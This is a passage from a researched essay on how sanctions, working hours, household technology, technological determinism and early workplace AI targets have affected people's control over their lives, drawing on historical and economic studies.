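Nicolas Guillou is a French judge at the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries people for war crimes and crimes against humanity. He was one of the judges who approved arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister, Yoav Gallant. On 20 August 2025 the United States put him under sanctions, according to Euronews (2026). He had not broken any law in France or the Netherlands, where the court sits.

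The sanctions rest on an order that President Trump signed in February 2025. Steptoe's *Understanding U.S. Sanctions Against The International Criminal Court* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that the order freezes any property a listed person has in the United States and generally forbids Americans and American companies from dealing with them. The order says the court has no legitimate basis to investigate Americans or Israelis, because neither the United States nor Israel is a member. The court answers that it may try crimes committed on the territory of its members, which include Afghanistan and Palestine.

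heise online's *How a French judge was digitally cut off by the USA* reports that the American companies Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal closed Guillou's accounts. Hotel bookings he made through Expedia were soon cancelled, even for hotels in France. He also lost the use of most credit cards, because European banks generally issue them through Visa or Mastercard.

His Canadian colleague Kimberly Prost lost cards issued in Canada and the Netherlands. In NPR's *What life under U.S. sanctions looks like for one ICC judge* (2026), she describes coming home to find that Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, no longer responded to her. She has kept some bank accounts, but even small transfers can fail, and she never knows which service she will lose next. AXA, the French company that insures the court's staff, has refused to pay her medical claims. Prost says American law does not require AXA to refuse, and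 she calls the refusal "a business decision."

Much of the harm came from European companies that chose to go further than they had to. A bank in Amsterdam or Paris may have no legal duty to follow the American order, but it probably needs dollars and American partners, and it can lose much more by offending the US government than by dropping one judge as a customer. The American decision therefore reached the judges through companies that had no dispute with them.

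The United States sanctioned Prost for a 2020 decision in which she and four other judges allowed an investigation into crimes in Afghanistan. A small part of the investigation concerned Americans, and prosecutors never pursued that part. Prost was not involved in the cases about Israel. By August 2026, half of the court's 18 judges were under sanctions. Prost says the United States is asking judges to decide cases according to its wishes instead of the law.

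In June 2026 she and two other judges sued in an American court. They had no hearing before the sanctions took effect, and a lawsuit can take years. Trump had also sanctioned court officials in his first term. Those officials got their cards back because Americans elected President Biden, who ended the sanctions in 2021.

On 9 October 2026 the United States sanctioned the court itself. A temporary licence allows some dealings with it for 180 days, until early April 2027. The State Department said the licence would give member countries time to address American concerns.

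### Can Europe protect people from American sanctions?

The EU's Blocking Statute forbids European companies to comply with certain foreign sanctions. It covers only the foreign laws on its list, so the European Commission would have to add Trump's order for the statute to apply. In *The Clock Is Ticking*, Reboul (2026) urges the Commission to do so before the licence expires. Prost would then have a stronger case against AXA, because the EU's highest court ruled in 2021 that if a company appears to have dropped a customer to comply with listed American sanctions, the company must prove that it had another reason.

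The statute has not worked well before. In 2018 the EU used it to protect trade with Iran from American sanctions, but many large European companies left Iran anyway. IO+'s *New U.S. sanctions against the ICC threaten European sovereignty* (2026) argues that Dutch banks likewise have more to fear from American penalties than from a European fine. European governments depend on the United States too. The Irish Times' *US-sanctioned international court judge urges Ireland to take a stand* (2026) reports Guillou's warning that the European project was in grave danger if fear of tariffs outweighed the importance of fighting crimes against humanity.

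Payment networks outside American control could help more, because shops and banks could use them without defying anyone. For example, after the United States sanctioned Alexandre de Moraes, a judge on Brazil's supreme court, in July 2025, Brazilian newspapers reported that a bank had cancelled his American-branded card and offered him one from Elo, a domestic network. Brazil's central bank also runs Pix, a public system for instant payments. The European Central Bank has said it could issue a digital euro in 2029 if lawmakers approve it in time. Guillou could then pay in a French shop without Visa or Mastercard, but a digital euro would not restore his Amazon account or make AXA pay Prost's medical bills.

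European governments could still cut people off from a public payment network. In December 2025 the EU sanctioned Jacques Baud, a retired Swiss colonel living in Brussels, whom it accused of spreading Russian propaganda. Banks in the EU had to freeze his money, and a digital euro would not have helped him. The EU must give him its reasons, and he can challenge them before its General Court. While he waits for a ruling, he needs official permission to use his money for food and rent.

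## Have people on balance gained or lost control over their lives?

Few people will ever have their bank account frozen. For most, it matters more how much of an ordinary week they can spend as they choose. Optimists have a strong case that people gained more control outside work than they gave up inside it, even granting that factory workers lost control over their pace and that British employees have less say over their tasks than in the early 1990s. Ford's workers accepted a bargain of this kind with the five-dollar day. Workers today have much shorter hours than Ford's workers did, as well as paid holidays, years of retirement and more money to enjoy them with.

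### How far working hours fell

The economic historians Huberman and Minns (2007), in *The times they are not changin’*, compiled working hours for eleven European countries, Australia, Canada and the United States. Average annual hours fell by almost half between 1870 and 2000:

| Hours per worker per year | 1870 | 1913 | 1929 | 1973 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 3,483 | 2,841 | 2,229 | 1,851 | 1,547 |
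| Germany | 3,284 | 2,723 | 2,128 | 1,808 | 1,463 |
| United Kingdom | 2,755 | 2,656 | 2,257 | 1,919 | 1,653 |
| United States | 3,096 | 2,900 | 2,316 | 1,942 | 1,878 |
| Average of 14 countries | 3,131 | 2,750 | 2,230 | 1,874 | 1,627 |

The economists Ramey and Francis (2009) assume that people need eleven hours a day for sleep, meals and washing, which leaves about 4,750 hours a year. A typical worker's job took up two-thirds of those hours in 1870 and about a third in 2000. Even if workers in 2000 had much less discretion on the job, their employers controlled far less of their lives.

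The figures before and after 1950 are not quite comparable, because the earlier ones are for full-time production workers outside farming, while the later ones cover all workers, including part-timers. For Denmark, the two methods give annual hours that differ by only 17 in 1950 but by 161 in 2000. Danish annual hours fell by almost 2,000 in total, so the change of method can explain only a small part of the decline.

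The starting date makes more difference. Gilmore, who compiled data from 120 countries for an OECD history of living standards, reports that working weeks of 60 hours or more were common in nineteenth-century manufacturing. A series that starts in 1870 therefore compares modern workers with people who already worked factory hours. It doesn't show how modern workers' free time compares with that of people like Thompson's farming weaver, whose hours nobody reliably recorded.

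### Why hours fell

Higher income is probably the main reason for the long decline in working hours. As people earn more per hour, they can afford to work less. Using records from 1870 to 1900, Huberman and Minns found that a 10 per cent higher hourly wage was associated with a 1.2 per cent shorter working week. American real wages have risen about ninefold since 1900, according to Ramey and Francis. If the same relationship had held, that rise would have shortened the week by just under a quarter. The average American worker's week fell by about 28 per cent, from 53 hours to under 38. This is a rough calculation, and studies of the period after 1950 find that wages had a weaker effect.

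Technology made much of this income possible by increasing how much people could produce in an hour. But employers with expensive machines also had a reason to keep them running, as Clark found in the textile mills. The American steel industry adopted a shorter week only in the 1920s, when it was under political pressure and fewer immigrants were arriving to take the jobs.

Rising income cannot easily explain why hours fell so quickly at certain times. About a third of the whole decline took place between 1913 and 1929. On the wage estimate above, pay would have had to rise almost sixfold in that time to cause a drop that large. Huberman and Minns point instead to political and social pressure after the First World War. In 1919 the newly founded International Labour Organization called for an eight-hour day, and several European countries wrote one into law. Britain and the United States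 didn't ratify the resolution, yet their hours also fell sharply, so legislation was only part of the reason.

Before the war, unions were weak in much of Europe, and workers gained more of their influence through voting. Belgium gave all men the vote in 1893, and parliament then passed a series of laws limiting work. Across Europe in the 1890s, countries where more people voted had shorter hours, but Huberman and Minns found no such relationship for 1870 to 1900 as a whole. In an earlier article, *Working Hours of the World Unite?* (2004), Huberman traced differences in national working hours to each country's legal, labour and political history.

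Politics also helps explain why working hours now differ so much between rich countries. In 2000 the average American worked about 400 more hours than the average German. Longer German holidays accounted for almost half the gap. European unions had pressed governments to guarantee paid leave, while American unions largely stopped campaigning for shorter hours after the Second World War, when their members wanted to buy more goods. The United States still has no legal minimum for paid leave.

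Huberman and Minns think the difference is older than these policies, because Americans already worked longer than Europeans at a given wage in the nineteenth century. Henning, in *The Logic of Another Time and Place* (2019), reads them as arguing against using government policy to shorten working hours in countries such as the United States and Australia, and uses New Zealand's history to dispute this.

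Nobody has established exactly how much each of these causes contributed to the fall in working hours. Income probably explains most of the long-run decline, while votes, unions and laws had more influence on when it happened and how far it went in each country. This weakens one version of the optimists' argument. Reorganised work helped make shorter hours affordable, but workers often had to press for them through votes and unions. Germans and Americans also worked with much the same machines but ended up with different hours, so the loss of discretion in the factory did not bring any fixed amount of free time.

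### How much of the time was free?

Hours at a job are only part of the work people do. Ramey and Francis therefore estimated leisure in the United States by subtracting everything else from the 168 hours in a week:

Leisure = 168 − 77 − 1.1 × (paid work + school) − housework

People aged 25 to 54 had about 32 hours of leisure a week in both 1900 and 2005. Their paid work rose from 29.6 to 31.3 hours a week, while housework, including shopping, repairs and most childcare, fell from 26.0 to 24.3. Leisure here is the time left in the week after subtracting paid work, housework, 77 hours for sleep and personal care, and a travel allowance equal to 10% of paid work hours.

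This is consistent with the large fall in hours per worker because many more women took paid jobs. Men of this age cut their paid work from 49 hours a week to 37, while women increased theirs from 8 to 26. Leisure for this age group rose by about five hours between 1900 and 1980 and then fell back.

Average leisure among people aged 14 and older rose from 36.9 hours a week to 40.6, or 10 per cent. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that productivity would rise between four and eight times within a century, and that people would work very little as a result. Productivity rose as he predicted, but leisure rose far less than he expected.

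The early estimates are uncertain. Extreme assumptions about how much people worked in 1900 could raise Ramey and Francis's estimate of the gain in leisure by three hours, and opposite assumptions would reduce it by at least two. The results depend as much on who is counted and what counts as leisure. In a working paper also called *A Century of Work and Leisure*, Ramey and Francis (2006) averaged over the entire population and found about the same amount of leisure as in 1900. The economists Mark Aguiar and Erik Hurst found that working-age Americans gained between four and nine hours a week from 1965 to 2003, partly because they counted more childcare as leisure.

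Optimists have a better case if they look at whole lives. An American born in 1890 who reached the age of 14 could expect about 96,000 hours of leisure over the rest of their life, compared with about 143,000 for someone born in 2000. Nearly all of the increase comes from living longer, and leisure rose only from 24 to 26 per cent of their time.

These figures measure how much time people have away from work, not how much control they have over that time. They count a consultant's evening on the sofa as leisure even if she spends it waiting for a client's message. They count school as work, although it gave many teenagers a better choice of jobs later. As Ramey and Francis point out, hours in a dull office job may also be easier to bear than the same number of hours in a mill.

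### Did appliances free women from housework?

The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan argued in *More Work for Mother* (1983) that household technology had not given women the free time that advertisers promised, partly because standards rose as machines made each task easier. Gas and oil stoves spared men and boys from chopping wood, but women still cooked. Families that had sent their laundry out or hired a laundress bought a washing machine, and the housewife did the washing herself. She also did it more often, because people came to expect clean clothes every day.

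Ramey and Francis's estimates fit her account fairly well up to about 1960. Between 1920 and 1960, when running water, refrigerators and washing machines spread through American homes, women aged 25 to 54 cut their housework only from 47 hours a week to 42. By 2005 it had fallen to 31 hours. Men of the same age did less than 4 hours a week in 1900 and 17 in 2005. These totals come mostly from time diaries, which are more reliable than asking people to recall their hours, although there are fewer diaries from the early decades.

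The later fall does not contradict Cowan, because she was mainly describing full-time housewives and the average covers all women. Suppose, for example, that housewives do 50 hours of housework a week and women with jobs do 28. If the share of women with jobs rises from 20 to 70 per cent, the average falls from about 46 hours to 35, even though neither group does less housework. Housewives did in fact cut their hours too, but part of the fall came from women moving into paid work.

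Jeremy Greenwood, Ananth Seshadri and Mehmet Yorukoglu argued in 2005 that household appliances were an important reason married women took jobs. If so, appliances did save labour, but families first used much of the time saved to keep their homes cleaner, and later to earn a second wage. The long delay suggests that something else also had to change, such as the jobs open to women and what people expected of wives.

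Women gained little free time over the twentieth century. Paid work and housework together took women aged 25 to 54 about 58 hours a week in 1900 and 57 in 2005, while men worked about 53 and 54. Economist Writing Every Day's *Women Have Always Worked More Than Men* extends the comparison to 2023. Women did gain control by earning their own income. A housewife in 1900 could often decide the order of her tasks, but she usually depended on her husband's wage. A woman with her own income can more easily leave a bad marriage or refuse a demand at home.

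### Do people feel more in control?

Surveys disagree about whether people feel they have gained control. The most widely used question about control over life as a whole comes from the World Values Survey, which began in 1981. People answer it on a scale from one to ten.

*Development, Freedom, and Rising Happiness* (Inglehart et al., 2008) used national surveys from 1981 to 2007 and found that happiness had risen in 45 of the 52 countries with enough data. It concluded that a growing sense of free choice was a major reason, and attributed that growing sense of choice to economic development, democracy and greater social tolerance. Someone who can now vote freely or live openly with a same-sex partner has gained a great deal of control, but not because of new technology. The surveys are therefore better evidence that people's lives became freer overall than that technology was the cause.

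Their explanation also relies on the link between feeling free and being happy. *The Freedom to Be Happy*, an analysis of survey answers from more than half a million people up to 2022, finds that how much control people feel they have predicts their life satisfaction better than their income does. Feeling in control may make people satisfied, but cheerful people may also rate everything highly, so it is hard to tell which causes which. The worldwide average in later survey waves is a poor measure of change because different countries take part each time.

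American psychologists found the opposite trend. *It's Beyond My Control* (Twenge, Zhang and Im, 2004) reviewed studies of "locus of control", which is whether people think their own actions or outside forces determine what happens to them. The review covered 97 samples of college students and 41 samples of children aged 9 to 14, about 25,000 people in total. Between 1960 and 2002, scores moved towards outside forces by 0.8 standard deviations, so the average student in 2002 saw life as more externally controlled than 80 per cent of students had in the early 1960s.

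That is a large shift, but the year in which people answered accounts for only 14 per cent of the variation in scores. Two students tested in the same year would typically differ by more than the average changed over forty years. The student population also changed, because far more Americans went to college in 2002 than in 1960. Twenge and Campbell (2008) acknowledge that most studies of this kind examine college students. Schoolchildren showed a similar shift, however, so wider access to college is less likely to explain all of it.

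In *Rethinking “Generation Me”* (2010), Kali Trzesniewski and Brent Donnellan analysed a much larger and later set of surveys, answered by 477,380 high-school seniors between 1976 and 2006, and found little evidence of a meaningful change in locus of control. Their samples represented American seniors better than a collection of separate studies could, but the surveys included fewer questions on the subject. Both results could be right if most of the shift happened before 1976, during the years of the Vietnam War and the Watergate scandal.

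The questions also differ. The questionnaire psychologists usually give to college students includes statements about whether luck decides who succeeds and whether ordinary citizens can influence the government. A student might think getting a good job depends heavily on the economy, and so score as externally controlled, but still give herself an eight out of ten for control over her own life. Her view of the job market might also be more realistic than a student's in 1960.

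People's answers also depend on what they are used to. Adaptation can hide losses, as with Emerson's cost reduction, but also gains. A woman who takes being able to open a bank account for granted may not count it as freedom, although her grandmother would have. Flat survey results over time could therefore mean that nothing changed, or that people's expectations changed as fast as their lives did.

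### Which groups gained?

Changes in leisure depended heavily on age:

| Leisure per week, United States | 1900 | 1980 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 14–17 | 49.0 | 54.0 | 54.0 |
| Ages 18–24 | 37.6 | 43.1 | 42.6 |
| Ages 25–54 | 32.5 | 37.1 | 32.2 |
| Ages 55–64 | 37.4 | 46.2 | 41.5 |
| Ages 65 and over | 47.9 | 63.4 | 61.7 |

People over 65 gained the most control, because many more of them could afford to retire. They can also expect to live longer than people their age could in 1900. Yet older people tend to feel more constrained than younger people, partly because of poor health, although their sense that they can master problems stays fairly steady. Teenagers replaced most of their paid work with school, so they gained less immediate freedom than the fall in working hours suggests, but they had better prospects afterwards.

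The case that people gained free time is weakest for Americans in the middle of their working lives, who as a group had no more of it in 2005 than in 1900, though they earned far more. The case is stronger for European workers, at least for paid work, because their hours kept falling after American hours levelled off. Women gained income of their own and men took on more housework, so neither group's experience can represent that of the whole population.

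*Effect of social class on personal control beliefs* (John and colleagues, 2023) describes class differences in how much control people feel they have. Money gives people more ways to use a free evening and makes it easier to leave a job, so an hour off is likely to give more control to a lawyer than to a courier who cannot afford to log off.

The people who lost control were often not the ones who later gained it. A mechanic whose trade disappeared at Ford in 1913 got little from the long retirement his grandchildren would enjoy. The same person can also gain and lose control in ways that are hard to weigh against each other. A retired Swede may have decades of free time that his grandfather never had, yet need his daughter's help to pay a bill.

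## Does technology develop a momentum that nobody controls?

Employers, banks and shops each made decisions that suited them, and together they left a retired Swede unable to pay a bill without his daughter's help. Nobody planned that outcome. Some writers think technology normally spreads like this. Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and drives social change. If that is true, people who lose control to a new technology have nobody to bargain with, and a different owner or a better law would change very little.

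### Do people still choose their tools?

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul made the best-known case that technology develops a momentum nobody controls in *The Technological Society* (1954, English translation 1964). He wrote about "technique", meaning any method that people have rationally worked out to be the most efficient, including filing systems and advertising campaigns as well as machines. Ellul argued that once people can measure which of two methods works better, they no longer have a real choice. For example, if a new operation saves four patients in ten and the old one saves three, a surgeon will use the new one without considering which she prefers. Ellul thought people had come to make most decisions this way, in workshops, government and private life. In his view, they still talked about happiness and justice but rarely asked what these required.

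The surgeon's choice is easy because everybody agrees on the purpose of the operation. In other cases people often disagree about the purpose, as Adler and Berggren did over the car plants at NUMMI and Uddevalla, and measuring efficiency cannot settle that disagreement.

Langdon Winner's *Autonomous Technology* (1977) explains how goals that are easier to measure may displace others. Winner, an American political theorist, described "reverse adaptation", or "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means". His best example is the multiple-choice test American students took to get into college. A computer scored it, so it could not measure how well they wrote. An official of the testing organisation said teachers had warned that schools would stop valuing writing if the test left it out. Schools had adopted the test to find out what students knew, but were starting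 to teach what it could measure.

Winner also described large organisations that look for a purpose. After NASA had put people on the moon, it proposed a space shuttle, trips to Mars and colonies on asteroids, and Winner thought the underlying argument was always for keeping the team together. Electricity companies spent millions advertising appliances that used a lot of power while warning of an energy crisis.

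He did not think machines ran themselves. In his comparison, the car still has a driver, but the driver has less say over where it goes than people suppose. The Frailest Thing's *Reframing Technocracy* quotes the question he considered most important, which is whether the same constraints would govern a technological society whoever held power in it.

The college test is a good example of momentum that nobody controls, or at least a better one than the electricity companies. Teachers, students and examiners might all regret what the test did to writing, but no single school could ignore it without harming its own students. The electricity companies are a poor example because their managers presumably knew what the advertisements were for, and a government could have stopped them.

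Ellul's critics thought he made technology sound too much like a living thing. In *Confronting the Technological Society*, Matlack (2014) describes a conference where Walter Ong, a Jesuit priest and English professor, agreed with much of Ellul's essay but objected that "he makes technology a Frankenstein's monster". Ellul rejected the most extreme predictions. In *The Technological System* (1980), he said that the system was not closed, and called the computer-run city in Jean-Luc Godard's film *Alphaville* a myth that would never come true.

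### How people came to need cars

In *Tools for Conviviality* (1973), Illich distinguished a radical monopoly from an ordinary one. If one company sold all the soft drinks in a country, thirsty people could still drink water. The monopoly would become radical only if nothing else could quench their thirst. Illich argued that cars had a radical monopoly in Los Angeles, whichever companies made them, because a city built for driving is too spread out to cross on foot.

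Illich noticed that many more people are against cars than are against driving them. Each driver reasons that one car adds very little to the traffic, so this is a collective trap like the late-night messages. He also thought that the reforms drivers campaign for, such as safer cars and wider roads, could make the trap worse, because people then drive more and those who would rather walk have even less room. After a generation or two, few people can imagine living any other way.

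Illich made a similar argument about housing. In 1945, owners had built 32 per cent of the single-family homes in Massachusetts themselves or taken full responsibility for building them. By 1970 the share was 11 per cent, even though tools and materials had improved. Illich blamed building codes, mortgage rules, unions and markets. In Thailand, where roads were replacing the canals that families travelled by boat, he pointed out that the World Bank had paid for the roads and the government had changed the law. People made these decisions and could have decided differently, so his examples support technological determinism less than his language suggests.

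In *Industrialism or Capitalism?*, Cleaver replied from a Marxist position close to Braverman's that Illich should have criticised capitalism instead of industrialism. Illich doubted that a change of ownership would help. He wrote that someone who stays in bed with flu in a market economy loses only a day's pay, while a government that provides free medicine may treat refusing it as disloyal.

Illich's certainty about the future is a reason for caution. He predicted that efforts to feed the world's poor would increase starvation by 1985, but the share of people in poor countries who went hungry fell, despite the famine in Ethiopia.

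### Kaczynski and Joy

The American mathematician Ted Kaczynski used Ellul's argument to justify murder. Between 1978 and 1995 his bombs killed three people and injured 23 others. *The Washington Post* published his 35,000-word manifesto in September 1995. Fleming (2021) traced its main ideas to Ellul, to the zoologist Desmond Morris and to the psychologist Martin Seligman. In *Searching for Ecoterrorism*, Fleming (2024) studied Kaczynski's journals and letters and concluded that he was motivated by opposition to technology, not by concern for the environment.

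In Fleming's summary, which UnHerd quotes, Kaczynski argued that nobody can control the technological system, so nobody can reform it, and only a revolution could prevent a catastrophe. Mosaic's *The Unabomber, Technology, Nihilism, and a World without Moral Order* (2023) mentions that Kaczynski corresponded with Ellul, who never became an anti-technology radical. People may be able to reform a system that nobody controls as a whole. Nobody controlled the labour market of the nineteenth century, but unions and voters shortened the working day.

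In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the argument to a much wider audience in a *Wired* essay called "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". He quoted a passage from a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, which predicted that people would let machines make more and more decisions because the machines' decisions would be better. Eventually society would be too complicated for people to run, and they would depend on the machines so heavily that switching them off would amount to suicide. Joy was disturbed to discover that Kaczynski had written the passage. One of Kaczynski's bombs had badly injured a friend of Joy's, and Joy called him criminally insane, but he thought the argument needed an answer. He proposed that people agree to give up research into the most dangerous technologies, which assumes that they are still able to give it up.

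### How could a system grow without anyone steering it?

Competition is the simplest explanation for this kind of drift, and it does not require technology to have a will of its own. A firm that refuses a cheaper method may lose its customers, and a country that refuses a new weapon may lose a war, so each adopts the technology whether or not it wants to. If competition is the main cause, close rivals should rarely refuse a useful technology, and refusals should be more common in isolated places and in groups that have agreed to abstain together.

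Another explanation is that people invest so much in a system that they cannot easily stop. The historian Thomas Hughes called this technological momentum, and one of his cases was the German chemical company BASF. Its engineers learned to make ammonia under high pressure and built very large plants, which supplied explosives during the First World War. Afterwards they used their spare skills and equipment to make methanol and then petrol from coal. By the time the petrol was ready to sell, oil had become cheap. BASF was by then part of IG Farben, which had spent too much to give up easily. In 1933 it accepted the Nazi government's guarantee of a price and market for its petrol. Hughes thought the company's commitment to the process helped draw it into cooperating with the regime.

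Hughes did not think momentum was permanent. In his view, people shape a system most while it is young, and a mature system has more influence on them. He thought a crisis could still change a mature system's direction. If he is right, old systems should be harder to change than new ones, even where competition is weak.

People may also lose the skills or services they would need to go back, as Illich feared. This is harder to test, since a skill may be rare only because few people want it. The Massachusetts figures show that fewer owners built their homes, but not that fewer could have learned to. A better test is whether people who try to go back find it harder than they would have a generation earlier. The Swedes looking for a counter where they can pay a bill would probably say they do.

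### Who decided what the bicycle and the telephone were for?

A common reply to technological determinism is that people develop technologies because they want them. EBSCO's *Technological determinism* gives the example of new drugs, which companies develop because people are already ill. Winner accepted that people's needs are real, but argued that companies create many of them through advertising and product design, so the needs do not independently control what companies make.

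The sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker made a stronger reply in 1984 by studying how the bicycle got its shape. In the 1870s the usual model had a very high front wheel. Young men admired it because it was fast and took some nerve to ride, while many women and older men saw a machine that could throw them over the handlebars. Pinch and Bijker argued that these groups in effect saw two different machines, and that the design settled only when enough of them accepted the same one. The low bicycle with a chain took nearly twenty years to become standard.

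The air-filled tyre shows how the meaning of an invention could change. John Dunlop introduced it in 1888 to reduce vibration. Racing cyclists did not mind vibration and laughed at the new tyre, until riders who used it began to win. From then on people saw it as a way to go faster, and almost everyone wanted it.

A determinist could use the same story, because racers could laugh at the tyre only until riders using it beat them. Winner complained in 1993 that studies like this one focus mainly on groups with enough influence to affect a design and leave out people who had no say but had to live with the result.

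The sociologist Claude Fischer's *America Calling* (1992) describes how telephone users, who had little influence over the telephone's design, changed what it was for. The men who ran American telephone companies, many of whom came from the telegraph business, sold it as a tool for doing business, ordering groceries or calling a doctor. They discouraged chatting, which tied up the lines. In 1909 a telephone manager in Seattle listened to a sample of calls from homes, classed 30 per cent of them as idle gossip, and wanted to reduce them. People chatted anyway, and women on isolated farms especially valued it. The industry did not begin to advertise the telephone as a way to keep up with friends until the 1920s.

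Before the Second World War, Americans could also give up the telephone. About 39 per cent of farms had one in 1920, but only 25 per cent in 1940. Small rural companies had let their lines decay, and during the Depression many families decided to keep the car and drop the phone. They could manage because shops and neighbours still dealt with people without one. This fits Hughes's view that people can change a young system more easily than an old one. After the war nearly every household got a telephone, so Fischer's evidence supports the claim that people could choose how to use it much better than the claim that they could refuse it for good.

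### Dafoe's attempt to reconcile the two sides

The political scientist Dafoe argued in *On Technological Determinism* (2015) that both sides can be right about different things. He reviewed 60 publications from three leading journals on technology and society and concluded that scholars mostly used the term "technological determinism" to dismiss other people's claims. He thought this had led them to neglect a serious idea.

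His explanation resembles natural selection. People do choose among technologies, and among ways of organising work around them, for many reasons. Some of these choices make a country or firm richer or stronger than its rivals. Over time the stronger ones conquer, outsell or outlast the others, or the others copy them to survive. The result can look as if technology had been heading there all along, although nobody was aiming for it.

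An invented example shows how slowly this can work. Suppose that workshops with strict discipline produce 10 per cent of an industry's output and grow by 5 per cent a year, while workshops that let people set their own pace grow by 2 per cent. If s is the share of output from strict workshops after t years, then:

s / (1 − s) = (0.1 / 0.9) × (1.05 / 1.02)<sup>t</sup>

| Years | Share of output from strict workshops |
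|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 20 | 17% |
| 100 | 67% |
| 200 | 97% |

A historian who studied twenty years of the industry would be right that owners had a free choice and mostly chose the relaxed workshop, even though strict discipline would almost completely take over over two centuries. But real industries seldom stay the same for that long, and a law that removed the advantage of strict discipline would hold the share of strict workshops at 10 per cent.

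Dafoe's argument depends most on scale. Determinism is more plausible over long periods and across whole groups of competing societies than in one town or one decade. The argument also requires competition strong enough that the losers disappear or copy the winners, and a technology that makes a real difference to wealth or military power. AI laboratories that fear their rivals may meet these conditions, while a family deciding whether to buy a television does not.

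Selection also does not always favour the cheapest or best design. If Noble was right about machine tools, numerical control was adopted partly because the Air Force paid for it. Competition does not always favour new technology either. For example, Sweden's government decided to protect cash mainly when it began to fear an attack.

### What happened when people refused?

The Amish, a Christian group of about 400,000 people living mostly in the United States, are the best-known example of people who decide together which technologies to accept. Around 1910 the Old Order Amish of Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, banned telephones from their homes. They worried that telephones would encourage gossip and that people would visit each other less. In the 1930s some families asked for a telephone they could use to call a doctor, and church leaders allowed several households to share one in a small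 outdoor hut. People can make urgent calls from the hut, but it is too cold and inconvenient for long chats, and a ringing telephone doesn't interrupt dinner.

Each local Amish church decides its own rules, and members normally confirm them twice a year before communion. Because a ban on home telephones covers everyone, no family is the only one without a telephone, so the Amish avoid the trap that Bursztyn and colleagues found among students on TikTok. In exchange, members give up some of their own discretion. Family and friends may shun a baptised member who breaks the rules and will not give way, and most members would have to start a life elsewhere with only eight years of schooling. Even so, around 85 per cent of young people choose to join, and the population doubles roughly every twenty years.

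The Amish show that people can refuse a useful technology, and their case fits Dafoe's account. They live in a country with a large army, so they do not have to defend themselves, and they can use its hospitals and pay neighbours to drive them. Where they have to compete, they have accepted more technology. As farmland became expensive, many Amish families opened workshops and sold to outsiders who expected to reach them by phone, and many churches then allowed telephones in or near the workplace. Mobile phones are harder to keep out of the house, and churches still disagree about them.

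Early modern Japan is a similar case on a larger scale. Japanese armies used guns in great numbers in the late sixteenth century. After the Tokugawa family united the country, it restricted gun-making, and military firearms hardly developed for about two hundred years. Many villagers kept guns to scare animals off their crops, so the writer Noel Perrin exaggerated when he described this in 1979 as giving up the gun. The rulers could safely let their weapons fall behind while no foreign power threatened them. American warships arrived in 1853, and within a few decades Japan had a modern army.

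The United States also gave up two projects that Winner uses as examples of organisations looking for a purpose, the supersonic airliner and the missile defence system. Congress stopped paying for the airliner in 1971, although aircraft companies needed the contracts and cities such as Seattle needed the companies. Britain and France built theirs, Concorde, but only their own state airlines bought it, so the United States lost little by not building one. Missile defence was harder to give up alone, because the Soviet Union might have gone ahead. The two countries agreed to limit it in 1972, and the United States shut its only site four years later. The agreement lasted only as long as both countries wanted it, and ended when the United States withdrew in 2002.

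Even the dominance of cars, Illich's main example, has proved partly reversible. Dutch cities made room for cars in the 1950s and 1960s, and cycling fell steeply. In 1971 traffic killed more than 400 children in the Netherlands. Parents and cyclists blocked streets in protest, and after the oil crisis of 1973 the government began to pay for cycle paths. The Dutch now make more than a quarter of their trips by bicycle, though they still own plenty of cars. Their old city centres were compact enough to cycle across, so the same change would have been much harder in Los Angeles.

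These cases suggest that refusing is easiest when people do it together and no rival can punish them for it. They cannot show how often refusal succeeds, because people remember the striking cases.

### The factory life that did not arrive

In *Wither The Industrial Revolution?* (Overcoming Bias), the economist Robin Hanson looks back at what people feared when factories were still fairly new, drawing on several imagined futures from around 1900 and the following decades. One was Yevgeny Zamyatin's novel *We*, in which citizens have numbers for names and march in step. These writers most feared scale. They had watched factories and firms grow, and imagined whole nations run the same way, with those at the top deciding what people ate, where they lived and whom they married.

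Hanson thinks these fears were overblown. Cities and firms did grow, but more slowly than the writers expected, and large organisations eventually stopped taking over more of private life. Canteen meals, for example, became more common for a time, but most people now avoid them. He attributes this mainly to rising incomes, which people used to keep their free time small in scale and flexible. That fits the history of working hours. A few novels are weak evidence of what most people expected, and some of the novelists meant to warn readers rather than make a forecast.

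A reader who commented on Hanson's post pointed out that factories prepare much of our food, even if we choose it ourselves, and asked who still knows how to cut up a whole chicken. Someone who doesn't know how has gained a wider choice of meals but depends more on the companies that supply them.

Hanson also observed that regimentation went furthest under communists, who thought large-scale command was coming anyway and set out to build it. Believing a technology is unavoidable can likewise help bring it about, because people don't bother to oppose what they think will happen regardless. Dotson (2015) studied how people come to believe this and connected the belief with the slogan "permissionless innovation", the idea that companies should be free to introduce new technology without asking first.

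Hanson did not claim that the danger had passed. He thought jobs were becoming more regimented and leaving less room for discretion, which agrees with the British surveys. He also wrote that if people became much poorer, they might find it hard to turn down canteen meals and dormitories, which are cheaper.

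## What has AI done so far to people's say over their work and choices?

American farm families could give up the telephone in the 1930s because the people they dealt with still managed without one. Some employees today cannot give up AI so easily. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that the online-shopping company Shopify has made effective use of AI "a fundamental expectation" of every employee, and that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not take up AI coding tools. Most studies so far cover programmers and other office workers, so they are a poor guide to how AI affects the jobs of cleaners or bus drivers.

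### A company that told its programmers to double their output

He and colleagues studied an unnamed mid-sized software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer emailed the research and development staff, asking them to double their productivity within twelve months by using AI. The company would measure productivity in merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues normally review before someone merges it into the product. The company paid for the AI tools and set no limit on their use.

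Its staff could apparently still refuse to use AI. Of the 564 developers whom He and colleagues could follow for at least three active months, 113 never used either of the two main tools, though some may have left before the tools spread. But developers who worked without AI faced the same target as everyone else.

The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. Among 564 of these developers, the average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. A developer's output rose by about 12 per cent when they started using AI, and rose further the more they used it.

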